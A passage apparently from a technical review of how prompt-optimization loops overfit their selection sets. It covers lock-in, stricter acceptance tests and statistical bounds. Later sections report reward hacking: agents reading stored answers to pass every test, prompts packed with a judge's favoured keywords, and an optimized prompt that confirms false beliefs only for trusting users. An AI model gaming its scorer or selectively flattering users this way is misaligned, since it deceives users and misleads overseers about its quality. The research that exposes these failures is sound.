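In the first round, the average predicted and observed values agree closely at 16 and 64 tasks, although individual settings can be several points off. With 16 tasks on Banking77, for example, the predicted value was 7.0 points and the observed value was 12.9. Scores overstate the gains from later changes only about half as much as they would on a fresh set. Lock-in would produce this pattern, because a change can win only by beating an incumbent score that already includes luck.

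It is less clear whether lock-in prevents real improvements. In rounds 11 to 20 of runs with 256 selection tasks, only 1.7% of rewrites beat the incumbent on the selection set, while 16% beat it on the held-out set. But most of those held-out gains were below 1.8 points, about the size of the measurement error, so they may not be real.

Hu and Tang also drew a new selection set of 64 tasks each round, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model on TREC. The loop accepted twice as many changes as it did with a reused set, and 39% of them were harmful, compared with 25%. The final held-out gain was 14.4 points with fresh sets and 21.3 with a reused one. These results suggest that lock-in can block harmful changes as well as good ones, but the evidence is weak because there were only three runs of each kind and those with fresh sets had fewer valid rewrites per round.

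### Validation scores in GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also ran the prompt optimizers GEPA and MIPROv2 with Qwen3.5-4B as the task model and a 27-billion-parameter model as the proposer. They scored the returned prompts on the same 600 held-out tasks. The table shows GEPA's results after 2,250 metric calls, averaged over five runs. The validation tasks are the selection set.

| Task | Validation tasks | Candidates in the pool | Gain on validation tasks | Gain on held-out tasks |
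|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 91 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| TREC | 64 | 32 | 26.6 | 20.4 |
| TREC | 256 | 9 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 91 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| Banking77 | 64 | 32 | 11.2 | 1.3 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.8 |

With a fixed number of calls, a smaller validation set leaves room for more candidates, and both changes increase the luck in the winning score. But the held-out gains were no smaller, so the extra search may have made up for the noisier selection. A badly inflated score is therefore a poor measure of how good the prompt is, though the search may still have chosen a good prompt. In separate runs on GSM8K, where the model already solved 95% of problems, GEPA with 16 validation tasks showed a gain of 6.2 points after 1,000 calls, but its prompts were actually 0.9 points worse.

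Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the model predicted from the number of candidates and the noise in their scores. Hu and Tang point out that the validation set had already influenced which candidates entered the pool.

MIPROv2 gives a cleaner comparison because it generated nearly the same 16 instructions whatever the size of the validation set. On TREC, the returned prompts gained 5.8 points on held-out data with 16 validation tasks and 11.4 with 256, and the overstatement fell from 5.5 points to 0.7. On Banking77, MIPROv2 with 16 validation tasks reported a gain of 5.0 points for prompts that were 1.6 points worse than the starting prompt on held-out data. The difference in overstatement between the two set sizes on that dataset could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

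### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If luck lets harmful changes through, an obvious remedy is to demand stronger evidence before accepting one. Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, argues that a greedy loop resembles a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and believes every positive result. PACE (Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation) replaces the greedy rule with a betting test:

1. Start with a wealth of 1, and run the incumbent and the rewrite on the same tasks one at a time.
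2. Ignore tasks on which both are right or both are wrong.
3. On each remaining task, bet half of the current wealth on the rewrite. If only the rewrite is right, multiply the wealth by 1.5. If only the incumbent is right, halve it.
4. Accept the rewrite as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and reject it if the tasks run out first.

If the rewrite is no better than the incumbent, the wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the test can stop early and remain valid. This guarantee covers a single rewrite, not the whole run. A rewrite with no losses needs eight wins to reach 20, since 1.5^7 is 17.1 and 1.5^8 is 25.6.

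Shawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 40 tasks for selection and a separate set of 120 to check each accepted change. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove. Greedy acceptance accepted about three changes per run, and 30 to 42% of them brought no improvement on the separate set. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful instruction. In a second experiment, the models sampled their answers at random and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. PACE accepted less than one change per run and left accuracy almost unchanged.

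In both experiments, a simpler paired test with a fixed number of tasks did about as well as PACE. Caution can also reduce the gain. When Shawn made the harmful instruction milder, so that removing it was worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points, while greedy acceptance gained all 18.

Hu and Tang compared several such rules. The McNemar test counts only the tasks on which the two prompts differ, and a rewrite with no losses needs at least five wins to pass. Select-then-confirm chooses the best rewrite on one half of the selection set and checks it on the other half. The Bayes gate uses an earlier pilot run to estimate how good rewrites usually are, then calculates the expected true gain of each new rewrite.

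The table shows the average change in held-out accuracy, in percentage points, with 16 selection tasks. The third column covers single decisions, each made on a fresh selection set. The fourth covers whole runs that reuse a selection set, averaged over the four settings of the larger study.

| Rule | Accepts the chosen rewrite if | One decision, fresh tasks | Whole run, reused tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
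| Greedy | It scores higher than the incumbent | −0.47 | +7.2 |
| McNemar | The test is significant at 5% | +0.06 | +2.0 |
| PACE | The wealth reaches 20 | +0.02 | Not tested |
| Select-then-confirm | It also beats the incumbent on the second half | +0.06 | +5.6 |
| Bayes gate | Its expected and measured gains are both positive | +0.28 | +5.0 |

For single decisions, greedy acceptance was the only rule that did harm on average. The Bayes gate did best, mainly because it accepted a change in only 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy acceptance. More than half of the changes the Bayes gate accepted were still harmful. Always choosing correctly would have gained 1.4 points per decision. With 128 tasks, every rule gained between 0.4 and 0.7 points.

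Over whole runs, none of the stricter rules did better than greedy acceptance. Select-then-confirm and the Bayes gate did not differ significantly from it overall, although the Bayes gate was significantly worse on GSM8K, where its estimates came from a single pilot run. The McNemar test missed most of the gains available on TREC. With 16 tasks, it accepted three changes in 32 runs, while greedy acceptance accepted 69. Hu and Tang did not test the published version of PACE over whole runs, but a variant with adjustable bets accepted nothing in their exploratory runs with 16 tasks.

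Lock-in may explain why greedy acceptance did so much better over whole runs than in single decisions. An incumbent with a lucky score already makes further changes harder to accept, and a strict test adds a second barrier. Lock-in may also explain why greedy acceptance looked worse in Shawn's experiments. Hu and Tang's loops scored each prompt once per task and stored the result, so an incumbent kept any lucky score. Random sampling in Shawn's second experiment could give the incumbent a new score each time, which would weaken lock-in and allow more changes. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

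### Keeping some tasks untouched

Correcting the reported gain is easier than improving the loop's decisions. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the incumbent after 19 rounds on 64 tasks that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a 20-round loop uses to score four rewrites per round on 16 tasks. For loops with 16 selection tasks, the table compares the reported gain with the gain on other held-out tasks.

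| Method | Average error | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Loop's own report | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Regression correction, using only the loop's own scores | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 untouched tasks | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 untouched tasks | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 untouched tasks | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The regression correction removes most of the average error but is still off by up to 8.5 points in individual settings, because it cannot detect luck that the incumbent built up on a reused set. Using untouched tasks removes the bias in every setting, but the remaining error of 5.7 points is almost as large as the average true gain of 6.2. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred tasks.

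These tasks remain useful only as long as nobody uses them to choose a prompt. Fang and colleagues recommend splitting labelled data into 10–20% for developing prompts, 40–60% for choosing among them and 20–30% for the final evaluation. Developers should finalize the list of candidates before they start choosing and leave the chosen prompt unchanged afterwards.

If tasks are scarce, a developer can split one evaluation pool repeatedly. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) keep the list of candidates fixed and use half of the pool to weight each candidate based on its score. They measure the candidates' weighted average performance on the other half, then repeat the process with ten different splits. They tested the method on mathematics and law questions with 11 open models and two kinds of prompt search.

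The winner's score on the whole pool was on average 1 to 3 points above the reference value, even though the searches had used separate tasks to generate the candidates. For mathematics prompts found by random search, the winner's score correctly showed whether tuning had improved on the default in only 21 of 44 cases, compared with 42 for repeated splitting. Part of repeated splitting's advantage arises because the reference value uses the same weighted average as that method, rather than the performance of a single winning prompt.

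### Candidates, rounds and selection-set size

The number of tasks used to score each candidate affects luck more than the number of candidates does. In the calculation for equally good prompts, going from 16 to 256 candidates raises the winner's luck by about 60%, while going from 16 to 256 tasks cuts it to a quarter. If noise is small compared with the real differences between candidates, the same increase in tasks cuts the luck to about a sixteenth. The loops fell between these two cases. Late in the pre-registered greedy runs, inflation relative to the starting instruction was 13.6 points with 16 tasks and 1.7 with 256, or about an eighth as much.

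Luck also inflates the winning score more in later rounds, though the increase slows. With a reused set of 16 tasks, the same measure of inflation averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20. GEPA shows a similar pattern as a larger budget adds both candidates and rounds. The table shows how many percentage points too high its reported gain is.

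| Metric calls | TREC, 64 validation tasks | TREC, 256 validation tasks | Banking77, 64 validation tasks | Banking77, 256 validation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.1 | −3.0 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| 2,250 | 6.2 | −1.9 | 10.0 | 3.7 |
| 4,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 10.5 | 4.6 |

The effect of the number of candidates alone is less certain. Hu and Tang divided 256 evaluations per round in several ways, from one rewrite scored on 256 tasks to 16 rewrites scored on 16 tasks each. The held-out gains varied too much between runs to show which division was best.

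Using fresh data in every round stops the current prompt from keeping the benefit of an earlier lucky score, but each round's reported gain still includes new luck. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) optimized the system prompt of a mental-health chatbot in eight cycles. Each cycle tested one to three new prompts on real users for about 48 hours and kept the one with the highest share of users returning the next day, if it beat the current prompt and passed safety checks. The winners' measured gains combined to a total improvement of 29.4%, but only two of the eight cycles were statistically convincing on their own.

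Zhu and colleagues then applied a regression correction, moving each winner's gain towards the average for all tested prompts, which reduced the total to 13.2%. Next-day retention across the whole chatbot product rose by 13.7% over the same period, close to the corrected estimate, although other changes to the app may have contributed. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, developed a similar correction for product experiments at Meta, with an adjustment specific to each experiment.

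## What a limit on scored candidates can guarantee

A cap on the number of scored candidates can limit, before the search starts, how much luck can inflate the best score. Several theorems bound the gap between a text's score on the selection set and its expected score on new tasks. In the simplest of them, the bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm. How useful the bound is depends on how many tasks the search uses and on what the proposer learns between rounds.

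### Texts fixed before scoring

Suppose a developer writes N texts before scoring any of them, then scores each on m independent tasks, with every score between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, all N average scores lie within

√(ln(2N/δ) / (2m))

of their expected values. A text's expected value is the average score that the same scorer would give it over an unlimited supply of similar tasks.

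Blum and Hardt (2015) derive this in *The Ladder* from two standard results. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one text's average is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²m). By the union bound, the chance that any of the N averages is off by that much is at most N times this bound. Setting 2Ne^(−2ε²m) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula. The table shows the bound for δ = 0.05.

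| Texts fixed in advance | 24 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.60 | 0.13 |

With 500 tasks, increasing the number of texts from 100 to a million adds only 0.04. As in best-of-n, the logarithm arises because choosing among N options makes a rare event at most N times as likely.

The bound is fairly tight. If 100 prompts each pass half of all tasks, luck adds about 0.26 to the winning score on 24 tasks and 0.06 on 500. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an estimate of the best candidate's score with an error of smaller order than √(ln N / m).

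The two-stage search by Zhou and Cheng comes close to meeting the theorem's conditions. It freezes a pool of 100 prompts, then scores 20 of them on 300 selection tasks. If those tasks played no part in building the pool, the bound is 0.11 when the search picks the 20 at random and 0.12 when it uses earlier scores to decide which prompts to test next. The second bound is only slightly larger because every prompt the search could test comes from the same pool of 100.

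### Counting the paths of an adaptive search

Most text searches use the results of earlier candidates to write new ones, so the list of candidates isn't fixed in advance. We can still count the texts the search could have written. Suppose each round produces K rewrites, and the proposer is told only which one the loop kept, or that it kept none. Each round then has K + 1 possible outcomes. If the developer also fixes the proposer's random seed in advance, the outcomes so far determine the next rewrites.

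Over T rounds, the starting text and the rewrites from every possible sequence of outcomes add up to at most (K + 1)^T texts. This list does not depend on the selection tasks, so the theorem applies with N = (K + 1)^T, and log N grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

With four rewrites in each of 20 rounds, the search scores only 80 rewrites, but the list contains about 95 trillion texts. With 16 tasks the bound is 1.06, which guarantees nothing because scores cannot differ by more than 1. With 256 tasks it is 0.26, about twice what it would be if the developer had fixed all 80 rewrites in advance.

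This count covers the greedy loops in Hu and Tang's larger study, because the study used these settings and its proposer read mistakes from a separate pool of tasks. With 256 tasks, they measured inflation of 1 to 5 percentage points, far below the guaranteed limit of 26 points.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version of this argument. If the earlier steps of an analysis can produce at most R different outputs, the next step is at most R times as likely to go wrong as it would be on fresh data. Over several rounds, R is the product of the number of possible outputs in each round.

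The same reasoning applies to significance tests inside a loop. Hu and Tang point out that the error rate of a test such as PACE holds for one fixed rewrite on fresh tasks, not for the best of several rewrites or for tasks that the loop reuses. Even with fresh tasks every round, keeping the total chance of a false acceptance below 5% over 80 rewrites would require raising PACE's acceptance threshold from a wealth of 20 to 1,600. A rewrite with no losses would then need 19 wins instead of 8.

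### When the proposer learns more

The count grows quickly if the proposer sees more than which rewrite won. With 256 pass-or-fail tasks, each score can take 257 values, so four rewrites have about 4.4 billion possible combinations of scores. After 20 rounds of this feedback, the bound is above 0.9.

If the proposer instead sees which tasks a text passed and failed, there are 2^m possible patterns, so the logarithm in the bound is proportional to m, and m cancels out. Seeing one pattern gives a bound of about 0.59 for a selection set of any size, and after three patterns the bound no longer guarantees anything.

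Written critiques are even worse, because a critique of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could take 50,000^100 forms. That adds 1,082 to the logarithm, compared with 1.6 for learning which of four rewrites won, if any. Counting can therefore no longer rule out overfitting, though this doesn't mean that reading a critique always causes it.

The source of the proposer's feedback therefore matters. In GEPA with separate feedback tasks, selection scores affect new rewrites only by determining which version becomes the parent. The IFBench run described earlier made 17 proposals and had at most 11 versions in its pool. Without the optional merge step, that allows at most 11^17 sequences of parents and 11 possible winners for each, which gives a bound of 0.28 on 300 tasks. This calculation does not apply if the same tasks are used for both feedback and selection.

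Blum and Hardt show how much an attacker can inflate a score on a machine learning competition's public leaderboard when the scores are detailed. The attacker submits random answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, keeps every submission that scores at least half, and then answers each question by majority vote among those kept. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, a rough calculation gives the combined answers a score of about 61%, although they are no better than guesses on new questions. The luckiest single submission would score only about 52.6%. The false gain from voting grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the gain from picking the best one grows only with the square root of that number's logarithm.

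A proposer that reads past prompts and their scores, as in OPRO, gets similar information. But a prompt cannot set the answer to each task separately, so it is unclear how closely a text search could imitate this attack.

### Revealing less about the selection set

One remedy is to release fewer scores. Blum and Hardt's leaderboard, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 0.1, the best score can improve at most ten times, however many submissions arrive. Each participant therefore sees only a few improvements and when they happened, so the number of possible feedback sequences grows slowly with the number of submissions.

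The same idea makes long searches easier to bound in a rewriting loop. Suppose a loop tests four rewrites per round on 256 reused tasks, accepts a change only if it gains at least 0.1, and shows the proposer only which rewrite it kept. After 1,000 rounds the bound is 0.37, whereas without the margin it would be vacuous. The drawback is that the loop rejects every improvement smaller than 0.1.

Blum and Hardt also recomputed the leaderboard of a real competition, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and got nearly the same ranking because there had been little overfitting to begin with. They suggest that participants who only check whether a new submission clearly beats their last one already act much like the Ladder. This may be why reusing test data often does less harm than it could in theory. Greedy loops are partly similar because they also keep only improvements, but they accept improvements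 of any size.

Running several searches on one selection set weakens the protection. *The Ladder* assumes one history per participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that with M accounts, the number of samples sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to M, up to logarithmic factors. A team that runs ten searches on the same tasks and pools the results is similar to a participant with ten accounts.

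Thresholdout, a method from Dwork and colleagues, lets an analyst work freely on a training set and use a holdout set only to check whether a score carries over. If the scores on the two sets are close, Thresholdout reports only that they are. If they differ, it returns a score with random noise added. The number of checks it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of failed checks stays below roughly the square of that size. These are only growth rates, so they may guarantee little for a selection set of a few dozen tasks.

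### How much the choice depends on luck

Counting treats every reachable text as equally dangerous, even if one of them is so good that it would win on almost any selection set. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit*, replace the count with information usage. This is the mutual information, I, between the noise in the scores and the final choice, or how much knowing one reveals about the other. For scores between 0 and 1, the average inflation of the chosen text is at most

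√(I / (2m)).

With N fixed candidates, I is at most ln N. For 100 equally good prompts and 24 tasks, the resulting bound on the bias is 0.31, slightly above the actual average of 0.26. Now suppose one of the 100 is clearly better and would win on 99% of the selection sets the developer might have drawn. Even if wins on the other 1% are spread evenly over the remaining prompts, I is at most 0.10 and the bound drops to 0.05. If the developer chooses a prompt without using the selection scores, for example by taking the shortest, I is zero and there is no bias.

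Randomizing the selection also lowers I. In simulations with 1,000 real effects among about 100,000 false ones, Russo and Zou compared a rule that always reported the highest scores with a random rule that favoured them. The random rule had much less bias but was less accurate when the real effects were of moderate size.

In principle, this approach can cover a proposer that reads critiques, because it depends on how much of the noise reaches the final choice. It is harder to apply, since estimating I would require rerunning the whole search on many resampled selection sets.

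The result also covers only the average error, so large errors can be more common than the result suggests, as *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) notes. Dwork and colleagues give a formula for the difference. If an error has a one-in-a-million chance on fresh data, one bit of mutual information can raise that chance to about 2.5%. If the earlier steps can produce only two outputs, which is also one bit, the chance is at most two in a million.

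### Counting prompts by how natural they are

Another approach is to count every prompt the search could return, regardless of how the search works. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a length of L, there are V^L prompts, so the logarithm of the count is L ln V. The resulting bound holds even if the proposer has read every answer in the selection set. A length limit therefore restricts how much luck can raise a prompt's score on that set, but not the behaviour the prompt can produce.

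Most of these prompts are gibberish that no search would return. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") take this into account by giving each prompt a prior probability, P, before anyone looks at the tasks. They then replace ln N with ln(1/P), so the guarantee is tighter for prompts that seemed likely from the start. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, use a language model, LLaMA-7B, to supply these probabilities. For a prompt tuned on m examples, the true error rate is at most the training error plus

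√((ln(1/P) + ln(m/δ) + 2) / (2m − 1)).

They tested this on CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with a short text for each class. A greedy search added one token at a time to these texts, each time choosing the token that gave the lowest training error. The table shows error rates and bounds in percent for the larger CLIP model. The ImageNet prompts were handwritten.

| Images | Training error | Test error | Bound from counting prompts | PAC-Bayes bound |
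|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2 | 18.0 | 47.1 | 26.6 |
| OfficeHome | 7.0 | 11.5 | 60.1 | 26.0 |
| ImageNet | 24.3 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 images per class | 2.0 | 13.8 | 167.5 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 images per class | 15.6 | 36.7 | 180.1 | 63.7 |

On ImageNet, the PAC-Bayes bound is within about 6 points of the test error. With 20 images per class, it is much looser but still below 100%. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Akinwande and colleagues replaced some training labels with random ones. Accuracy fell on both training and test images, which suggests that the search could not find prompts that fit the random labels.

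The bound is valid only if CLIP was not trained on the images used to tune the prompts, which is difficult to check because CLIP's training data are not public. The same uncertainty applies to prompt searches on language models when the selection tasks come from public benchmarks.

Long prompts and small selection sets make the bound useless. Suppose a system prompt has 500 tokens with an average negative log-probability of 2 nats each under the language model, so ln(1/P) is 1,000. With 300 tasks, the formula adds 1.30 to the training error. Reducing this addition to 0.1 would take about 51,000 tasks.

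A better prior can lower the guaranteed limit on error. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) first tell the language model what the prompt is for, which makes sensible prompts more probable. They tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on hate speech detection, using only about 150 to 300 examples, and had the search minimize the limit directly. With a one-line description of the task, the search chose "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 11.2% and a guaranteed limit of 46.8%, with 90% confidence. Without the description, it chose a different prompt, with a limit of 88.2%.

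When the search maximized accuracy instead, it produced a long definition of hate speech. That prompt had the lowest training error, 8.7%, but a test error of 14.1% and a bound of 163%. Favouring natural prompts may therefore improve performance as well as the guarantee, though the test errors' confidence intervals all overlap. The bounds also differ partly because the search tested some prompts on more examples than others. When adjusted to 160 examples per prompt, the bounds for these three prompts are 46.8%, 73.4% and 95.3%.

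Madras and colleagues also fitted the context to prompts from an earlier search. The resulting prompt had the lowest test error, 10.4%, but a looser bound of 69.5%. Their theorem allows a prior that depends on data, but examples used to build the prior cannot also count towards m.

### Reporting a result after the search

These theorems give safe limits, but a developer usually wants an estimate with error bars. SIREN, the repeated-splitting method from the previous section, provides one for a list of candidates that the search has already frozen. Zhang and colleagues require a separate pool of evaluation tasks, so it does not matter whether the proposer read critiques or how many rounds it ran.

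Each task in the pool affects the estimate by changing the candidates' weights in some splits and their measured performance in others. SIREN calculates both effects for each task, then randomly reweights the tasks many times to see how much the estimate varies, without rerunning the search. In simulations with closely matched candidates, its confidence intervals contained the target in 93.7 to 96.0% of cases. When the method always picked the top scorer instead of using gradual weights, that share fell as low as 89.8%.

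The guarantee is approximate and improves as the pool grows. It also applies only when the deployed candidate is chosen at random with probability proportional to e^(score). With scores between 0 and 1, this rule barely favors the higher-scoring candidates. Given two prompts that score 40% and 30%, for example, it picks the better one 52.5% of the time. The estimate is therefore close to a plain average over the shortlist.

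A developer who plans to deploy only the best prompt can score it on fresh tasks instead, and the bound for a single text then applies. The winner's score on the evaluation pool is sometimes reliable too. For law questions and prompts tuned with DSPy, it correctly showed whether tuning had helped in 40 of 44 cases, the same number as SIREN.

### The same scorer on new tasks

In all these results, the expected value is the average score that the same scorer would give on similar tasks. If the scorer overrates a certain phrase, the expected value includes that error.

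Wahi's limit on how much the scorer's average error can change is M × √(KL/2). It resembles the bounds on luck but is not divided by m, the number of tasks, so adding tasks does not tighten it.

Suppose a developer writes only one prompt, which tells the contract reviewer to begin every explanation with keywords the judge rewards. The judge passes 80% of the explanations on 500 clauses. With 95% confidence, it would pass between 74% and 86% of explanations on similar new clauses. This guarantee is about as strong as these theorems can give for 500 clauses, because the developer tested only one candidate, but the explanations may be no better than before.

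## When the search exploits the scorer's systematic errors

If the scorer rewards the same shortcut on every task, a prompt that uses the shortcut can keep its high score on new tasks without being any better than the prompt it replaced. Detecting the shortcut requires an evaluation that does not share the scorer's errors, such as expert review or hidden tests.

### Measuring luck and exploitation separately

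The amount by which a prompt's selection score exceeds its true score on new tasks has two parts:

(selection score − proxy score on new tasks) + (proxy score on new tasks − true score on new tasks).

The first part is inflation, and the second is the gap between proxy and true score. Suppose the contract judge passes 80% of explanations on the selection set and 76% on new clauses, but experts accept only 45% of the explanations on the new clauses. Inflation is then 4 points, and the gap is 31 points.

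Some of that gap may have existed before the search. If the judge passed 50% of explanations under the original prompt and experts accepted 45%, the gap started at 5 points and the search added the other 26. In the comparison of training, selection and prompting, Wahi suggests reporting this increase alongside the two scores, to distinguish a judge that was always too generous from one that the search exploited.

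More scoring by the same judge reduces random error but leaves the judge's systematic errors in place. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) describes a search in which a language-model judge compares the outputs of two prompts at a time. In one test, the search had to find the best of 20 fixed instructions, using either this judge or an oracle that always preferred the more accurate instruction. It found the best instruction by the fourth round with the oracle. When it used the judge, its choice reached about second place on two tasks, but on a third it stayed between sixth and eighth place as the rounds continued. A stronger judge improved the result on that task. Sixth to eighth place out of 20 is still better than the average random pick, so the judge's errors limited the improvement without reversing it.

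### Four incidents in production

Wahi's production report, the source of the keyword prompt in the first section, describes several ways a score diverged from real quality. Testing on new tasks would have exposed only some of them.

| Incident | Result according to the score | Result according to another check | Would new tasks, scored the same way, reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt full of the judge's preferred terms | Pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% | Precision at identifying defects did not change | No |
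| Agents read stored answers | 100% of 47 cases passed | 68.1% passed without access to the answers | Only if the new answers were out of reach |
| Judge tuned on a small sample | 80% agreement with reference scores | 51.9% agreement on the full set | Yes |
| Labels with the wrong sign | Agreement with the labels improved | The prompt lost correct rules | Not if the new labels had the same fault |

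The optimizer could infer that the judge favoured certain terms, although nobody told it so. The system showed a diagnosing model the failed cases and the judge's verdicts, and the judge had been failing sound explanations that lacked a standard phrase. The size of the rise from 23.1% to 80.0% is less certain than it appears, because the two rates must cover different numbers of explanations. The suites that score explanations have at most 19 cases, and no single number of cases up to 19 can produce both percentages.

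In the second incident, the agents under test could open files left over from earlier evaluations, including the expected answers. This happened in six suites, and every affected run scored 100%, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% in clean runs. A faulty test case exposed the problem because its reference answer treated a single full stop as a fatal violation, which an agent would not have concluded without seeing the answer. Removing the agents' access to the files fixed the problem. Limiting the number of candidate prompts would not have helped, since an agent could use the files in a single run.

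The third incident is mostly a case of overfitting. If the judge matched 12 of the 15 codebases used for tuning and 28 of all 54, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The reference scores also changed, however. Engineers had scored the 15 codebases, while a model calibrated against those engineers had scored the rest. (Wahi gives the size of the tuning set as 15 in one place and 10 in another.)

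The fourth incident comes closest to overoptimization in the strict sense. A bug in the data pipeline labelled some violations as compliant, including an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission, the scorer counted this as a mistake, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt. The score improved while the agent became worse at its task. Wahi does not report how much worse.

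All four observations come from one developer's systems, which used a single family of models, and they do not show how often such failures occur.

### Early evidence from rewritten essays

Researchers had seen similar failures in 2024, when most work on overoptimization still concerned trained models. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had a language model revise 23 college application essays. The same model served as judge, scoring each essay from 1 to 10 and suggesting improvements, and as author, rewriting the essay in response. After five rewrites of each essay, three human annotators rated each version using the same criteria.

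With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last rewrite. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also too high, but the human ratings improved in the later versions. Grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which GPT-3.5's scores and the annotators' ratings both improved steadily.

How much the judge overrated essays depended on its context. A second copy of GPT-3.5 that scored each essay without the preceding conversation gave ratings close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's ratings and the human ones also stopped being statistically significant when the author and the judge were given different numbers of earlier drafts. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the author and the judge to misinterpret the criteria in the same way. If so, a developer can remove part of the error by having the judge score each candidate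 in a fresh conversation.

Each rewrite in this loop replaced the previous draft regardless of score, so the equivalent of n in best-of-n was 1 throughout. Even without selection, the judge's comments steered the author towards text that the judge overrated.

Pan and colleagues also discuss *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to attract more engagement and the tweets became more toxic. The score didn't measure toxicity, so engagement could genuinely improve while toxicity got worse. The study used simulated readers instead of human ratings.

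### Sycophancy written into a prompt

A text search can also find exploits more elaborate than a list of keywords. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll applied GEPA and reinforcement learning to tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. One task concerned sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, which Wang and colleagues describe as exploiting a feature that merely correlates with reward.

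In this task, simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas, such as being tracked through the tiles in their home. Notes from earlier conversations showed that some users trusted AI advice uncritically and others were sceptical. The reward was higher when the model agreed with the trusting users. To score well, a model had to work out which kind of user it was talking to and encourage false beliefs only in the trusting ones.

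GEPA found this strategy, and one optimized prompt told the model to check the notes for how the user handled information, then either debunk the idea or confirm it. The other two tasks gave similar results. In one, the model answered multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a hint towards a wrong answer that the reward treated as correct. In the other, a model built chains of words and then criticized its own work, and a grader that read the criticism gave lower scores when the model admitted flaws.

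Across the three tasks, most GEPA prompts that caused frequent exploitation described the strategy. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit the reward at similar rates mentioned the strategy less consistently in their reasoning. In the sycophancy task, these models very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently.

But reinforcement learning was better at maximizing the flawed reward. In two of the three tasks, no optimized prompt achieved as high a reward as the trained model.

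### When reinforcement learning finds more loopholes

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, give the strongest evidence that text-based methods find fewer exploits. They built 72 simulated systems of rules, each with a score that a model could raise by following the letter of the rules while defeating their purpose. Thirty-two were based on real regulations that authorities later amended to close loopholes. Another 20 contained planted loopholes, and the last 20 put the same loopholes in fictional worlds.

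Every method could generate 60 strategies per environment, and the model could always read the scoring criteria. Reinforcement learning generated six in each of ten rounds and updated the weights after each round. The best-of-n baseline drew all 60 at once from the original model. IterPrompt worked in rounds without changing the weights, and EvoPrompt combined and altered earlier strategies. In reinforcement learning and IterPrompt, each successful exploit led to a new rule against it, which the model saw in later rounds.

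The table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each method found. A language model matched strategies to loopholes and agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| IterPrompt | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

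Reinforcement learning clearly did best on real regulations. It roughly matched EvoPrompt on planted loopholes and did worse than both EvoPrompt and best-of-n in the fictional worlds.

The widely quoted 25-fold gap comes from a single environment, where the model tries to increase engagement on social media. IterPrompt scored 720 there, and reinforcement learning scored roughly 18,000. The score grows with the size of the simulated audience, so a plan can multiply its score by reaching more people, without using more loopholes. Wahi also warns against treating the ratio as a general measure of how much more reinforcement learning exploits a scorer than IterPrompt does.

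Three explanations for the lead on real regulations are worth separating.

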